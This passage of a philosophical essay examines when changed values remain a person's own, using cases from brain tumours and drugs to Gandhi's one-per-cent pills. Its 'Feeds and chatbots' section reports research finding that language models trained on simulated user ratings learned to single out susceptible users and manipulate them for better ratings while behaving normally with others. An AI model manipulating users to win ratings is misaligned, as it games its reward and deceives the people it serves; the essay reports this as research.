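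The better reply is to restrict the view to values that there are reasons for or against. The man then objects because somebody secretly tampered with him, whether or not there are reasons for his new taste. This seems right, but it means that the reasons view can't fully explain why people object to imposed changes.

### Whether the reasons have to be good ones

Chuck worked hard to become wholehearted about cruelty, and he presumably thought he had reasons to. Raz's criterion depends only on what a person takes to be a reason, so by that standard Chuck's change was his own work. If we require genuine reasons, his change fails along with Sally's, because he had no good reason to become crueller.

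Callard leans towards the stricter standard. She told Marshall that nobody can become bad by aspiring, because aspiration is a way of learning about value and people can't learn what isn't true. On her account, people are responsible for their bad values only if they are to blame for not aspiring to better ones.

Under the stricter standard, we have to decide which values are better before we can decide whether a change was legitimate, even though these were meant to be separate questions. The standard is also hard to apply to one's own change. Someone who joins a cult may think she half sees something holy in its hymns and practise devotedly to see more, just as Jane does with symphonies. If there is nothing holy in the hymns, the cult member isn't aspiring, but she may have no way of knowing that.

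Garnett, in *Ghost-Written Lives*, has a more basic objection to defining autonomy in terms of true values. Being able to recognise what is valuable and governing oneself are both good, but they are different goods. Countries can govern themselves badly, and he sees no reason why people can't. By this reasoning, Chuck's values could be appalling and still be the result of self-government. The looser standard allows for this, but anyone convinced by a bad argument also meets it.

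### Judging only the new values

If we need to know which values are better anyway, we could evaluate the new values and ignore the process that produced them. One critic argues for this approach to ordinary influence between adults, as when people fall in love, admire a teacher or lose an argument. The critic rejects "heightened scrutiny", the view that a change calls for extra moral suspicion just because it came from another person. Dramatic changes deserve critical reflection, especially when they are sudden, but the critic thinks we should reflect on the changes themselves.

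Heightened scrutiny can extend even to rational persuasion. Akhlaghi's right to make transformative choices for oneself can rule it out, and the philosopher George Tsai worries even about persuasion that appeals only to aims the listener already has. Suppose a woman prone to altitude sickness is trying to climb Mount Whitney, and a friend points out that a bowl of pasta would help. On Tsai's view, even this could in theory interfere with her authorship of her own life.

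The critic attributes such worries to an "ethos of authenticity", a loose set of ideals about being true to oneself and not losing oneself. These ideals appear on tea-bag tags as well as in philosophy. In its crudest form, the ethos is advice to stay the same. A more sophisticated version allows people to change only into fuller versions of what they already are. Anyone who accepts either version will be disturbed by how easily love, grief and friendship transform people. The ethos is hard to argue with because its supporters tend to take it for granted instead of defending it.

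One argument against heightened scrutiny is that we are bad at telling inner sources of change from outer ones. In another of Akhlaghi's examples, Jack wants to persuade Jill to turn down a full scholarship to college. We are meant to see Jill's wish to go as her own and Jack as the intruder, but other influences shaped her wish too. The values that feel most like our own are often the ones we absorbed early and slowly, while those that feel foreign reached us faster, when we were old enough to notice. If so, part of the preference for drift over imposed change may come from failing to notice drift. That is not a reason to favor drift, because in an unjust society some of the values people absorb slowly are among their worst.

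Heightened scrutiny also has a drawback, since a person who guarded against all influence from friends would miss much of what makes friendship worth having. Friends each change a little to make it easier to understand and like each other. Someone with very different friends may develop several versions of herself, which can be awkward when those friends meet. The critic sees this variety as one of the good things in life and thinks it is more useful to ask which of her friendships are good than which version of her is real.

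### The Deferential Wife

The best-known example of a person who is too open to influence is the Deferential Wife, from a 1973 essay by Thomas Hill that Garnett quotes at length. She wears the clothes her husband prefers, entertains the guests he chooses, has sex whenever he wants to, and moves to a new city for his job. She tends not to form interests and values of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. She is happy and proud to serve him. Many readers feel that she isn't fully autonomous, though nobody forces her to live this way.

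The critic of heightened scrutiny finds her hard to believe in. She must have had parents and friends before she met her husband, and she has presumably disagreed with him about something. More importantly, her life is bad in ways that have nothing to do with where her values came from. She wears uncomfortable clothes, spends her evenings with boring guests, has bad sex, and has hardly any friends. We can't tell how much of our dismay is about her openness to influence and how much is about the life it has led to. (The murder in Sally's story causes the same difficulty.)

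The critic suggests that the wife may have too few influences rather than too many. In the 1970s, women in her position joined feminist consciousness-raising groups, where they made friends who saw them differently than their husbands did. Some of them left their marriages as a result. Those women needed other people's influence to change, and warning them against influence might have prevented that change.

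Garnett thinks the problem is how the wife relates to her husband's will. She defers to him, in Garnett's sense, because she treats the fact that he wants something as an especially weighty reason to do it, whatever it is. A robber's victim is in a similar position, since she has the same reason to do whatever the robber demands, whether that is handing over her purse or standing on one leg. But the victim has this reason because the robber threatens her, while the wife supplies it herself.

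Garnett's definition excludes trust in experts. Suppose a patient discovers that his doctor prescribed medicine X because she hates him, though she believes Y would be best. If he relies on her expertise, he should take Y. The definition also excludes love. A loving daughter may refuse to let her elderly father move in with her because he would be better off in a care home, while a deferential daughter would take him in just because he wanted it.

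The critic reads Garnett as favouring heightened scrutiny because Garnett cares whether a motive comes from someone else, which is only partly fair. If the husband's enthusiasm had taught his wife to love opera, she would now go for the sake of the opera, and Garnett wouldn't call that deference. He also doesn't think the way she acquired her values makes her unfree, since she may have learned them the same way as everybody else. He compares her to a soldier who freely enlists and then has to follow orders, because she may have freely chosen a life in which she governs herself less.

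Christine Korsgaard discusses a similar character, Harriet in Jane Austen's *Emma*, who makes all her major decisions by asking Emma what to do. Korsgaard says that Harriet lets a law outside herself govern her. But she means outside Harriet's rational will, so Harriet would be just as unfree if she followed her own appetites. When someone smokes a cigarette against their better judgement, doing so because they feel like it is no better than doing so because a friend offered it. Korsgaard therefore gives no special reason to distrust other people, and her view is closer to the idea that changes should be based on reasons.

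### Waking up kinder

The claim that only the new values need scrutiny is harder to defend when the change is imposed and its results are good. Suppose the psychologists visit Ruth, a rather cold accountant who has never spoken to the old man next door. They increase her concern for other people and change nothing else. The next morning she notices that he can't clear the snow from his path, so she does it for him. A week later she learns about the operation and is glad of it.

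Many people would still object, but probably to what the psychologists did rather than to Ruth's kindness. The psychologists broke into her house, took a risk with her mind, and made a decision that was hers to make. If a storm had changed her in the same way, most of her friends would think she had been lucky. She can be furious with the psychologists and still go on clearing the path, and it would be perverse to insist on a second operation to make her cold again.

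Ruth's case is more complicated on the reasons view. The change wasn't legitimate because it didn't come from any reason she saw, even if the psychologists acted because she had good reason to be kinder. But her kindness now responds to reasons, since she clears the path because her neighbour can't. So a person can apparently acquire a value illegitimately and, by acting on it, come to hold it for good reasons.

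A better objection to looking only at results is that somebody has to judge them, and the change may have altered that person's judgement, as it did with Sally. Suppose people reviewing their own new values catch nine out of ten bad ones if the change left their judgement alone, and none if it altered their judgement too. Approval on reflection is then good evidence in the first case and worthless in the second, and a person can't tell which case she is in without knowing how she changed.

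Defenders of the results view can accept this, because it treats a value's origin as evidence about how good the value is, not as a separate defect. The same suspicion would then apply to slow changes that alter a person's judgement, such as the change in the police recruit.

On the results view, we distrust Sally's change because it made her want to kill people, and we should distrust it just as much if she had drifted into wanting this over twenty years. That would explain why nobody would want to live next door to either Sally or Chuck, but not why many people who would fear them equally would blame only Chuck.

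## Mixed cases: people who act through experience, and causes that act on the brain

In Sally's case, another agent acts directly on the brain. Most drift involves neither another agent nor direct action on the brain, so cases with only one of these features are a better test of which one matters. A company can deliberately change someone's tastes through the experiences it gives her, and a tumour can change them by acting on her brain without anyone intending it.

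The table gives each position's prediction about whether the new values are suspect.

| | No agent, experience | Agent, experience | No agent, brain | Agent, brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | The resident and the police | Advertising | Natalie's storm | Sally's psychologists |
| Personal identity | Acceptable | Acceptable | Suspect if large and sudden | Suspect if large and sudden |
| Historical view | Acceptable if it engages her judgement | Acceptable if it engages her judgement | Suspect | Suspect |
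| Present-structure view | Depends on her mind now | Depends on her mind now | Depends on her mind now | Depends on her mind now |
| Manipulator-focused view | Acceptable | Suspect | Acceptable | Suspect |
| Reasons view | Depends on her reasons | Depends on her reasons | Suspect | Suspect |
| Results view | Depends on the new values | Depends on the new values | Depends on the new values | Depends on the new values |

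The historical view and the manipulator-focused view always agree in the last column and always disagree in the third. In the other columns, they may agree or disagree. The table leaves out people who act on their own brains, because it is unclear whether someone's earlier self counts as another agent.

### Wants that producers create

In *The Dependence Effect*, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith (1958) argued that a want has less claim on society's resources if the people who profit from satisfying it also created it. He imagined a man whom demons give a passion every morning for silk shirts, kitchenware or orange squash. It makes sense to find him the goods, however odd the passion. But if he had bred the demons himself, and every purchase stirred them up further, he might do better to get rid of some demons than to buy more goods.

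Galbraith objected that producers create a want, through advertising and the example of other buyers, and economists then cite that want to show that production is urgent. He therefore did not object to a want merely because it came from outside, and he allowed that society could have good reason to satisfy wants with bizarre or even immoral origins.

*Hayek for the 21st Century* (DiLorenzo, 2025) reprints a 1961 reply by Friedrich Hayek, who thought that people are born wanting only food, shelter and sex, and learn all their other wants from other people. In his example, nobody would want novels if nobody had written any, and schools deliberately teach children to like them. He argued that if learned wants didn't matter, most of human culture wouldn't either.

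This is a good answer to Galbraith's statement that urgent wants must be "original" with the person who has them, but a weaker answer to his point about circularity. Suppose an advertisement makes a woman feel 5 points worse for not owning a certain perfume, and buying it removes those 5 points. She feels the same as she did before the advertisement, but she has paid for the perfume. A novelist who teaches her to enjoy novels may leave her 5 points better off than before. Both producers created the want they satisfied, so the cases differ in what she gains from having the want, as the results view predicts.

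Hayek also conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers wanted. He denied that any producer could do this, because each one competes with all the others and with the example of the consumer's neighbours. Together they shape her tastes, but none of them controls the result.

The manipulator-focused view needs something like Hayek's distinction, because advertisers and literature teachers both intend to change what people want, and condemning every such intention would condemn the teachers too. Garnett's account avoids this by measuring how specific the intention is and how much more likely the influence makes the intended result. By that measure, a magazine advertisement that persuades one reader in a thousand hardly subjects anyone to a foreign will.

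### Feeds and chatbots

A recommender system, the software that chooses what a user sees next, comes closer to the producer Hayek thought impossible. It gives one person thousands of small experiences and uses her response to each to adjust the next, much as Yaffe's captor corrected his prisoner. Yet the company may want only more viewing time, and Finley's obsession with jazz could be a side effect that nobody there intended or knew about.

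In 2024 Micah Carroll and colleagues analysed this problem formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Most earlier methods for making AI systems serve people's preferences assumed that those preferences stay fixed, but the paper's model lets the system's actions change them. Suppose a viewer rates nature films at 6 and conspiracy clips at 2, but a month of clips would raise his rating of them to 9. If a system scores each day by his ratings on that day, a year of nature films earns 6 × 365 = 2,190 points and a year of clips earns 2 × 30 + 9 × 335 = 3,075. A system that maximises its score would therefore show him the clips and change his tastes.

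Always using his original ratings would remove the system's incentive to do this, but also its incentive to introduce him to anything he could learn to love. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each either allowed influence that people would object to or was too cautious to be much use. Pettigrew's adopter faces the same difficulty, except that here someone else's software makes the choice.

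Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues later tested whether systems learn to influence people in practice. They trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate those users into giving good ratings. Even when only 2 per cent of the simulated users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with the rest.

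Experiments on real people have mostly measured opinions. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had 2,306 Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. On a 100-point scale, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

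Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran a much larger set of experiments in the same year, with 76,977 people, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, while tailoring its arguments to the individual made little difference. In one follow-up, 36 to 42 per cent of the immediate effect remained after a month.

A person can change her mind about a tax because she has learned what it costs, while her values stay the same. Much of the persuasion seems to have worked this way, since the most persuasive models relied largely on giving people a lot of information. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Someone who believed the false claims was still responding to what looked like reasons, so her change of mind passes Raz's looser test but fails the stricter one.

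Experiments on social media feeds come a little closer to values. In a study published in 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reordered the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days to show them more or fewer posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms. The users' feelings towards the other party shifted by about 2 points out of 100. A shift of that size every ten days would add up to 73 points in a year, so the effect presumably levels off or fades, but the experiment was too short to show which.

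In *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, published in 2026, Germain Gauthier and colleagues reported a seven-week experiment with about 5,000 American users. Switching from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one made users' opinions more conservative, including on which policies should have priority. It didn't significantly change which party they identified with or how hostile they felt towards the other side. People's priorities depend on what they believe as well as what they care about. A user who comes to rank crime above health care may just think there is more crime.

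Switching the algorithm off didn't reverse the effect, because users had started following conservative activists while it was on and kept following them afterwards. The software began the change, but the users' own choices helped sustain it, so it is hard to call the result simply imposed or their own.

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, lead them to value judgements that weren't authentically theirs, or get them to act against their values. They found a severe risk in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, though the rate was higher for personal subjects such as relationships. Users tended to rate the riskier conversations more favourably. The study measured risk within a conversation, not whether anyone's values were different months later.

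None of these experiments shows a lasting change of values, so they don't yet show whether feeds and chatbots do to people what the cult did to Elsa. If they do, Yaffe can criticise the result even if no one intended it, because he thought even a robotic tutor could track a pupil's development. Waller's principle would not cover an unintended change, because it requires an effective intention.

### Outside forces and whole societies

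If technology can change the outlook of millions of people at once, their individual judgement may seem to play little part in the change. Nickel (2025), in *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change*, calls one version of this idea the Bypass Model, which explains changes in a society's values entirely by outside forces, such as technology and political power, rather than by individual experience.

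The philosopher N. J. Pleasants makes a similar argument from his own life. He grew up in Britain in the 1960s and 1970s with many racist and homophobic attitudes. He no longer has them, but he can't remember any experience that made him give them up. He concludes that changes in the structure of society explain most of the shift.

Nickel replies that the experiences may have been too ordinary to remember. An anthropologist who worked in Jordan between 2009 and 2015 heard people adjusting to new norms of courtship and marriage in everyday talk about housekeeping and children. Nickel also points out that a new technology often leaves people unsure what to think, and that this uncertainty, which the Bypass Model leaves out, helps explain why a society gets stuck or responds arbitrarily.

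His first reply shows only that Pleasants *could* have made such adjustments. Nickel thinks that people whose views become more extreme online may not notice the change at first. But even if the Bypass Model were right about societies, individuals could still have had a say in what they came to value. A closed bridge can explain why 10,000 drivers took another road, even though each driver chose her own route. In the same way, the contraceptive pill can help explain why sexual morality changed in the twentieth century, even if many of the women who took it had thought hard about what they valued.

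### A tumour and a drug

Natalie's storm is imaginary, but changes in the brain do sometimes alter people's desires without anyone intending it. The neurologists Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow described an American schoolteacher who began collecting pornography, including images of children, in 2000, when he was about forty. He later made sexual advances to his young stepdaughter. According to *From Neuroscience to Law*, he had no previous record of sexual interest in children. A court convicted him, and he failed a treatment programme because he couldn't stop asking people for sex.

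CBS News' *Tumor Goes, So Does Bad Behavior* reports that he went to hospital with a headache the day before his sentencing, and doctors found an egg-sized tumour pressing on his right frontal lobe. Surgeons removed it and the urges faded. About a year later the tumour partly grew back and he started collecting pornography again. The urges subsided after a second operation.

The urges came and went with the tumour twice, which is good evidence that it caused them. It is less clear that the teacher's values changed. Burns thought the tumour might have released urges that were already there, and Swerdlow said the teacher knew that what he was doing was wrong. On Mele's definition, a person values something only if he believes it to be good, so the teacher may have kept his old values and lost the ability to act on them.

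Other cases suggest the same thing. *The Neuroanatomical Bases of Pedophilia* (Joyal, 2023) reviews 64 people, 63 of them men, who began to behave sexually towards children after brain damage or disease. Most also acted impulsively in other ways, and Joyal concludes that the damage usually weakens self-control in general rather than creating a new sexual interest. Of the 26 patients whose earlier sexual interests were on record, five had already been attracted to children, and some of the other 21 may have hidden the attraction.

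The case is therefore weaker evidence against the manipulator-focused view than it first seems. Nobody manipulated the teacher, yet many people would still excuse him at least partly. A defender of the view can reply that he lost control of himself, which excuses people whatever caused it. Frankfurt can say much the same if the teacher didn't want these urges to move him. Natalie's case is harder for both to explain because she is in full control of what she does.

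The surgery is a better test than the tumour. It acted directly on the teacher's brain and changed what he wanted, yet hardly anyone would call his recovered restraint alien or illegitimate. So direct action on the brain isn't enough to make a change suspect. The historical view can accept this, because the operation restored a state of mind that he had developed before the tumour and that fitted his belief that the behaviour was wrong.

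Some drugs for Parkinson's disease also change what people want. They act on the brain's dopamine receptors, including those in its reward pathways, and some patients who take them start to gamble compulsively. The gambling surprised doctors because patients with the disease tend to be cautious. *The role of dopamine in risk taking* puts the lifetime rate of pathological gambling at 1.7 to 6.1 per cent among people with Parkinson's disease, compared with 0.9 to 2.5 per cent in the general public. In *Impulse control disorders and dopamine agonists*, Martins, Faria and colleagues (2021) found estimates of 2.6 to 34.8 per cent of patients for impulse control disorders of all kinds.

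These ranges are wide, and the two for gambling overlap. *Drugs-Induced Pathological Gambling* counted 94 suspected cases in Italy between 2002 and July 2018 and concluded that the link between the disease, its treatment and gambling was still unclear. The risk is higher for patients who already seek novelty or have a history of drug or alcohol abuse. The drug may need an existing susceptibility to have this effect, and the patient still has to visit the casino and enjoy winning. So the change probably happens partly through experience, even though a drug starts it.

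*Gambling Disorder during Dopamine Replacement Treatment in Parkinson's Disease* (Pirritano, Plastino and colleagues, 2014) describes the disorder as a failure to resist gambling impulses despite severe consequences. A patient who hates her gambling fits that description, and on most positions the urge isn't fully hers. But another patient, say a retired bookkeeper, might decide while taking the same drug that caution has wasted her life and that she is happiest at the roulette table. If her doctor lowered the dose, she would go back to thinking that roulette is for fools.

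The positions differ on the bookkeeper. If she is wholehearted about her love of roulette, Frankfurt has to say that it is as much her own as her earlier caution was. On the manipulator-focused view, nothing is wrong with the change either, because her doctor only wanted to steady her hands. On the reasons view, her new value is suspect because it depends on the dose and not on anything she has found out about roulette. It is also suspect on the historical view if the drug bypassed her judgement and left her unable to shed the value.

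Doctors often treat such gambling by changing the medication, and most of us would probably want them to suggest this to the bookkeeper. That favours the historical and reasons views only slightly, because we might just be worried about her savings. If the drug had made her fond of birdwatching instead, few people would be eager to reduce the dose.

### Tracy's machine

People can also act on their own brains. *Self-Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (Matheson, 2023) describes Tracy, who at 25 wants revenge on George because he got a job she had expected. She decides to wait until he has a family and more to lose. In case she changes her mind, she builds a machine that will, in fifty years, give her an irresistible desire to kill him, and then erases her memory of building it.

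Over the next ten years Tracy meets kind people and slowly becomes kind herself. She falls in love with George and marries him, and they have children and grandchildren. When she is 75 the machine switches on, and she kills him.

According to two standard accounts, Tracy is fully responsible for the killing. On the first, her responsibility traces back to her decision to build the machine. On the second, the whole fifty years are a single action, as when a commando plants a bomb that goes off later. Matheson disagrees. The younger and older Tracy are the same person, since an unbroken psychological chain connects them, but they share no attitudes. He calls them "practically distinct" and thinks it is almost as if somebody else had manipulated the older woman.

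Matheson doesn't excuse Tracy completely, though. Tony, a man with a similar character, commits a murder after neuroscientists give him the same kind of desire, and Matheson thinks Tracy is more responsible than Tony. In his view, resenting her would no longer be fitting, but she still owes an apology for what she did at 25, because duties can survive a change of character. One could reply that she owes the apology for building the machine, which leaves open whether she is more responsible than Tony for the killing itself.

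Tracy's case counts against Mele's exception for people who arrange their own bypassing. Taken literally, the exception implies that the desire to kill George is her own, because she arranged to have it. The woman who asked a hypnotist to make her love running is different, because she still wants to love running when the hypnosis takes effect. The exception would be more plausible if it covered only people who keep the attitudes that led them to arrange the change.

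This repair would still allow people to improve themselves with drugs. In the philosopher Thomas Douglas's paper *Moral Enhancement*, a man called Smith can take a pill that weakens one of his emotions and so gives him better motives. Douglas argues that Smith may take it under certain conditions. *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* objects that such a treatment undermines self-determination even if the person consents, because it bypasses his reasoning and makes him a passive recipient, whereas therapy and education take effort. But Smith can reason about whether to take the pill, and when the pill takes effect he will still have the aims that led him to take it, unlike Tracy, who had lost hers decades before the machine switched on.

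Tracy's case is hard for the manipulator-focused view because nobody else's will is involved. Defenders of the view could treat her younger self as another agent, but they would then have to explain why people may bind their later selves in other ways, such as by taking out a mortgage. The young Russian also tried to bind his later self, but he did it with a document that dealt with his land and didn't change his later desires.

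### Green walls and calming sprays

Neuroethicists separately debate whether it matters that an influence works directly on the brain. The philosopher Neil Levy defends a parity principle, according to which altering a mind should be judged morally by how it affects the person, not by the means used. He bases this partly on the extended mind thesis, the claim that mental states can extend beyond the skull into things such as notebooks. If they do, Levy argues in *Rethinking neuroethics in the light of the extended mind thesis*, interventions in the brain aren't especially problematic just because they are internal.

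The legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel object that direct interventions bypass people's psychological capacities, and so leave them with mental states that they control less and that reflect less of who they are. Levy could accept much of this, since a loss of control is one way an intervention can affect a person. The dispute would then be partly about the factual question of whether people have less control over what a drug does to them than over what an advertisement does.

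In *Neural and Environmental Modulation of Motivation*, Douglas compares three hypothetical prisons. In the first, the superintendent sprays the corridors with a visible substance that makes prisoners less aggressive by acting on their brains. In the second, the spray stops a virus from spreading and doesn't affect anyone's mind. In the third, the superintendent paints the corridors a soothing green, which reduces aggression as much as the first spray. Each superintendent announces her plan beforehand, and none of the measures carries health risks.

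Douglas expects most people to object more to the calming spray than to the antiviral one. Both enter the prisoners' bodies, so the extra objection must be to what the calming spray does to their minds. But the green walls do the same thing to their minds, and he sees nothing wrong with the walls.

One reply is that a superintendent has authority over her walls but not over the prisoners' brains. Douglas answers with a dilemma. If the spray oversteps her authority because it enters their bodies, the objection is again about bodies. If it oversteps her authority because of how it affects their minds, we need to know what is wrong with affecting minds in that way, and any good answer would apply whether or not she ran the prison. He also considers that the walls work through perception and the spray doesn't, but concludes that this can't explain the moral difference either.

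His argument matters for the historical view because the painted walls affect prisoners through experience without engaging their judgement. A prisoner calmed by the paint hasn't assessed a reason to be calm, and neither has one who inhaled a drug. The table's columns separate experience from direct action on the brain, but the historical view depends on a different distinction, between influences that engage a person's capacities and influences that bypass them. Anyone who holds it must therefore treat some ordinary influences the same way as the spray.

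Some ethicists draw a similar line by asking whether the person takes an active part in the change. Therapy needs the person's effort, whereas a drug or a coat of paint affects her whatever she does. In *If Nudges Treat Their Targets as Rational Agents, Nonconsensual Neurointerventions Can Too*, Douglas (2022) argues that if recent defences of nudges succeed, they also show that some brain interventions done without consent don't subvert people's rationality.

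Ivanković (2023), in *What (if anything) morally separates environmental from neurochemical behavioral interventions?*, is more sympathetic to the common intuition. He compares pairs of cases with equally strong effects. For example, one city reduces suicide and violence by planting parks, and another by adding small amounts of lithium to the water. He considers three possible differences: whether the influence invades the body, whether people can find out about it and avoid it, and whether some influence of that kind is inevitable, as it is with the colour of a wall but not with drugs in drinking water.

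Ivanković doubts that any one of these differences is enough to separate the two kinds of influence. A doctor who scents her examination room with vanilla to make patients trust her uses a chemical that they inhale, as she would if she sprayed the hormone oxytocin, yet the vanilla seems much less sinister. He cautiously concludes that the differences together can separate the two kinds.

The differences on his list are better reasons to limit what superintendents, doctors and cities may do to people than to doubt that the resulting attitudes are people's own. A prisoner who never agreed to the calming spray has a complaint against the superintendent. But if, in the quieter corridors, he befriends a man he used to fight and comes to care about him, the friendship is as much his own as it would have been if she had used green paint instead.

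## Small steps and approval: does consent at each stage make a change legitimate?

The prisoners in Douglas's example had no say in what the superintendent sprayed. Suppose she had instead used tiny doses and asked each prisoner's permission before every one. A change that someone accepts a little at a time looks like one they made themselves. Much drift seems acceptable for the same reason, since the person was content with each small change as they made it.

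### The one-per-cent pill

erratio (2010), in *Gandhi, murder pills, and mental illness*, imagined a pill that would make murder seem acceptable to Gandhi without changing any of his other values. Gandhi, as a perfect pacifist, would refuse it, because he doesn't want his future self to do things he now finds intolerable. The blogger Scott Alexander took up the story in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*. His Gandhi turns down the murder pill even for $1 million. But then someone offers him $1 million to take a different pill, which lowers his reluctance to murder by only one per cent. A man with 99 per cent of Gandhi's reluctance is still most unlikely to kill anybody, and the money could save lives, so he accepts. Then the same offer comes again.

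On reflection, the original Gandhi might agree to take five pills and no more. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth has only 95 per cent of the original's reluctance to kill, cares a little less about pacifism, and wouldn't much mind going down to 90. If each successive Gandhi accepts another five-point drop, the last one will be a mass murderer.

The slow pill in Sally's tea was secret, but Gandhi knows what his pills do and agrees to take each one, so nobody has deceived or forced him.

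Suppose we measure a woman's readiness to hurt people on a scale from 0 to 100, and she always approves of a shift of up to 5 points. At 0 she approves of moving to 5, at 5 she approves of moving to 10, and twenty approved steps take her to 100. But at 0 she would have rejected even a move to 10. Approval isn't transitive. She can approve of becoming someone who would approve of a further change, and still reject that further change herself. Her consent to each of the twenty steps therefore doesn't amount to consent to the whole change from 0 to 100. Parfit's strong connectedness isn't transitive either.

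A series of small changes can be legitimate even if the person at the start would have rejected the result. Imagine a man who starts at 100 on a scale of cruelty, as cruel as Chuck, and softens by 5 points at a time until he reaches 0. At the start he would have despised the man he was going to become, but hardly anyone would hold this against the change. The starting self's objection therefore doesn't settle whether the change is legitimate, any more than the later selves' consent does.

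How a change is divided into steps does matter for judging anyone who plans it. Suppose a dealer sells Gandhi the pills one at a time because he knows Gandhi would refuse all hundred together. Gandhi consents to each pill, but not to the dealer's plan. A cult does something similar if it asks a recruit first for an evening, then for a weekend, and finally for her savings. The dealer and the cult could have asked for consent to the end result. When values drift without a planner, nobody could have asked for that consent because nobody knows the end result in advance.

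Gandhi's slide also depends on his not looking ahead. Pettigrew describes an approach called sophisticated choice, in which a person predicts what she will choose later and treats it as a consequence of what she chooses now. Suppose there are 100 pills, and Gandhi at each stage will accept only a final result within five points of where he then stands. A Gandhi who has taken 95 pills will take the rest, because he will end up only five points away. A Gandhi who has taken 94 can see that one more pill will lead to 100, which is six points away, so he stops. By the same reasoning, a Gandhi who has taken 88 will stop, and so will one who has taken 82, and so on down to 4. The original Gandhi therefore takes four pills and earns $4 million.

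This protection is fragile. If there were 96 pills, the stopping points would be 90, 84 and so on down to 0, and he would refuse even the first one. Someone whose values are drifting doesn't know how many steps there will be or what her later selves will tolerate, so she can't do the calculation.

### What slow change is good for

Gradual change still has advantages, none of which Sally had. Someone who changes by degrees can compare her new outlook with one she still partly shares. Her friends have time to tell her that she has become harsh. If she dislikes a small step, she can often reverse it easily, and she still has nearly all of her old judgement when she decides whether to.

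But each step may weaken the wish to turn back. Suppose a woman takes one of Gandhi's pills every day, and her wish to turn back starts at 100 and falls by a point with each pill. She will make the effort to get help only while that wish is above 60, which gives her 40 days. If her sister remarks on her temper on day 20, she will see a doctor, but if nobody mentions it until day 50, she may agree that she has changed and not mind. Gradual change gives her time to object, but it protects her only if somebody notices in time.

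Alexander thinks real slippery slopes resemble Gandhi's case when changing a rule also changes people's opinions about how the rules should change. He suggests the Catholic Church may fear that if it gave up one traditional practice, people might respect tradition less and want to give up more.

He also describes playing a computer game late at night when he has work the next day. At midnight, ten more minutes of play seem worth more to him than ten minutes of sleep. He makes the same judgment at 12:10 and is still playing at sunrise. He will be miserable at work and wish he had stopped, whereas Gandhi never regrets taking the pills because his old values don't return. A lack of regret after a slow change is therefore weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

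But becoming less willing to turn back isn't always a bad sign. Daniel also became less willing each week to give up jazz, because he was hearing more in it. Judging only by his willingness to stop, he couldn't have distinguished his own progress from Gandhi's decline.

### Fences and what they cost

Alexander proposes that Gandhi commit himself in advance. He could swear to take only five pills, or give a friend his most treasured possessions to destroy if he takes a sixth. The number five matters only because he chose it as his limit. Alexander calls such a limit a Schelling fence, after "Schelling point", a term for an arbitrary point that people treat as a dividing line.

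The threat has to be large enough and involve something the later Gandhi will still care about. Five more pills would earn him $5 million, so the threat of losing possessions worth $1 million to him won't stop him. If he stakes his reputation as a man of peace, each pill will make him care less about losing it.

A fence also takes an option away from the later self. The Gandhi with 95 per cent of his reluctance would like to build his own fence at 90, but his earlier self has prevented this. Pettigrew calls the general difficulty the binding problem. In his social media example, he could install an app at 12:59 that will log him off after five minutes. This would give him the short break he wants now, but at 1:05 he would want to stay on and be unable to. Many philosophers think that removing an option someone would have chosen reduces that person's autonomy. If autonomy belongs to each successive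 self, the earlier self has gained by reducing the later one's autonomy, but if it belongs to the whole person, she may simply have directed her own life.

In cases of temptation, it is easy to side with the earlier self, because the old preferences soon return and the person is glad of the app. After a lasting change, the old preferences don't return, and a limit on change may hold someone to an outlook she has good reason to abandon. If Pleasants had sworn as a teenager never to move more than 5 points from the attitudes he grew up with, he would still have most of his prejudices.

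As a milder commitment, Gandhi could promise that after every five pills he will talk to a friend who has taken none, and stop if she objects. This leaves room for learning, because she can listen to his reasons. But it works only if her judgement hasn't shifted along with his. It could fail for the police recruit, whose closest friends may all be police officers whose judgement has shifted in the same way.

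### Steps that never lead in a circle

Approved steps might count for more if preferences changed in an orderly way, and the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker has tried to show that they do. Economists judge an economy by how well it satisfies people's preferences, but the economy also shapes those preferences. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013), von Weizsäcker compares this to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table. He thinks such a rod can still be useful if we know how its length changes.

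He hypothesizes that preferences are adaptive, meaning that people come to favour what they are used to. (Elster used the term more narrowly, for sour grapes.) More exactly, if someone who is used to x prefers y, she will still prefer y to x once she is used to y. For example, a Berliner who would rather live in Paris will prefer Paris even more after moving there.

Von Weizsäcker calls a series of changes an improving sequence if the person prefers each situation to the one before, judging by the preferences she formed in that earlier situation. She might refuse to jump from A to B but still reach B by small steps that she welcomes, as Gandhi does. Von Weizsäcker asks whether we could then call B better than A, provided that no such steps lead back from B to A.

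We couldn't rely on approval at each step if the steps might lead in a circle, and adaptive preferences alone don't rule this out. In one example, someone used to A ranks three options in the order B, A, C. Once she is used to B, her ranking is C, B, A, and once she is used to C, it is A, C, B. Her preferences are adaptive throughout, but she moves from A to B, then to C, and then back to A, and welcomes every move.

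To exclude such circles, he makes further assumptions about a person who chooses between baskets of goods and whose preferences depend only on what she has consumed before:

- **Continuity.** A very small change in the baskets or in her preferences doesn't overturn a definite preference.
- **Non-satiation.** She always prefers a basket with more of every good.
- **Regularity.** An indifference curve joins baskets that she likes equally. If experience changes her preferences, the old and new curves through any given basket either coincide or meet only at that basket.

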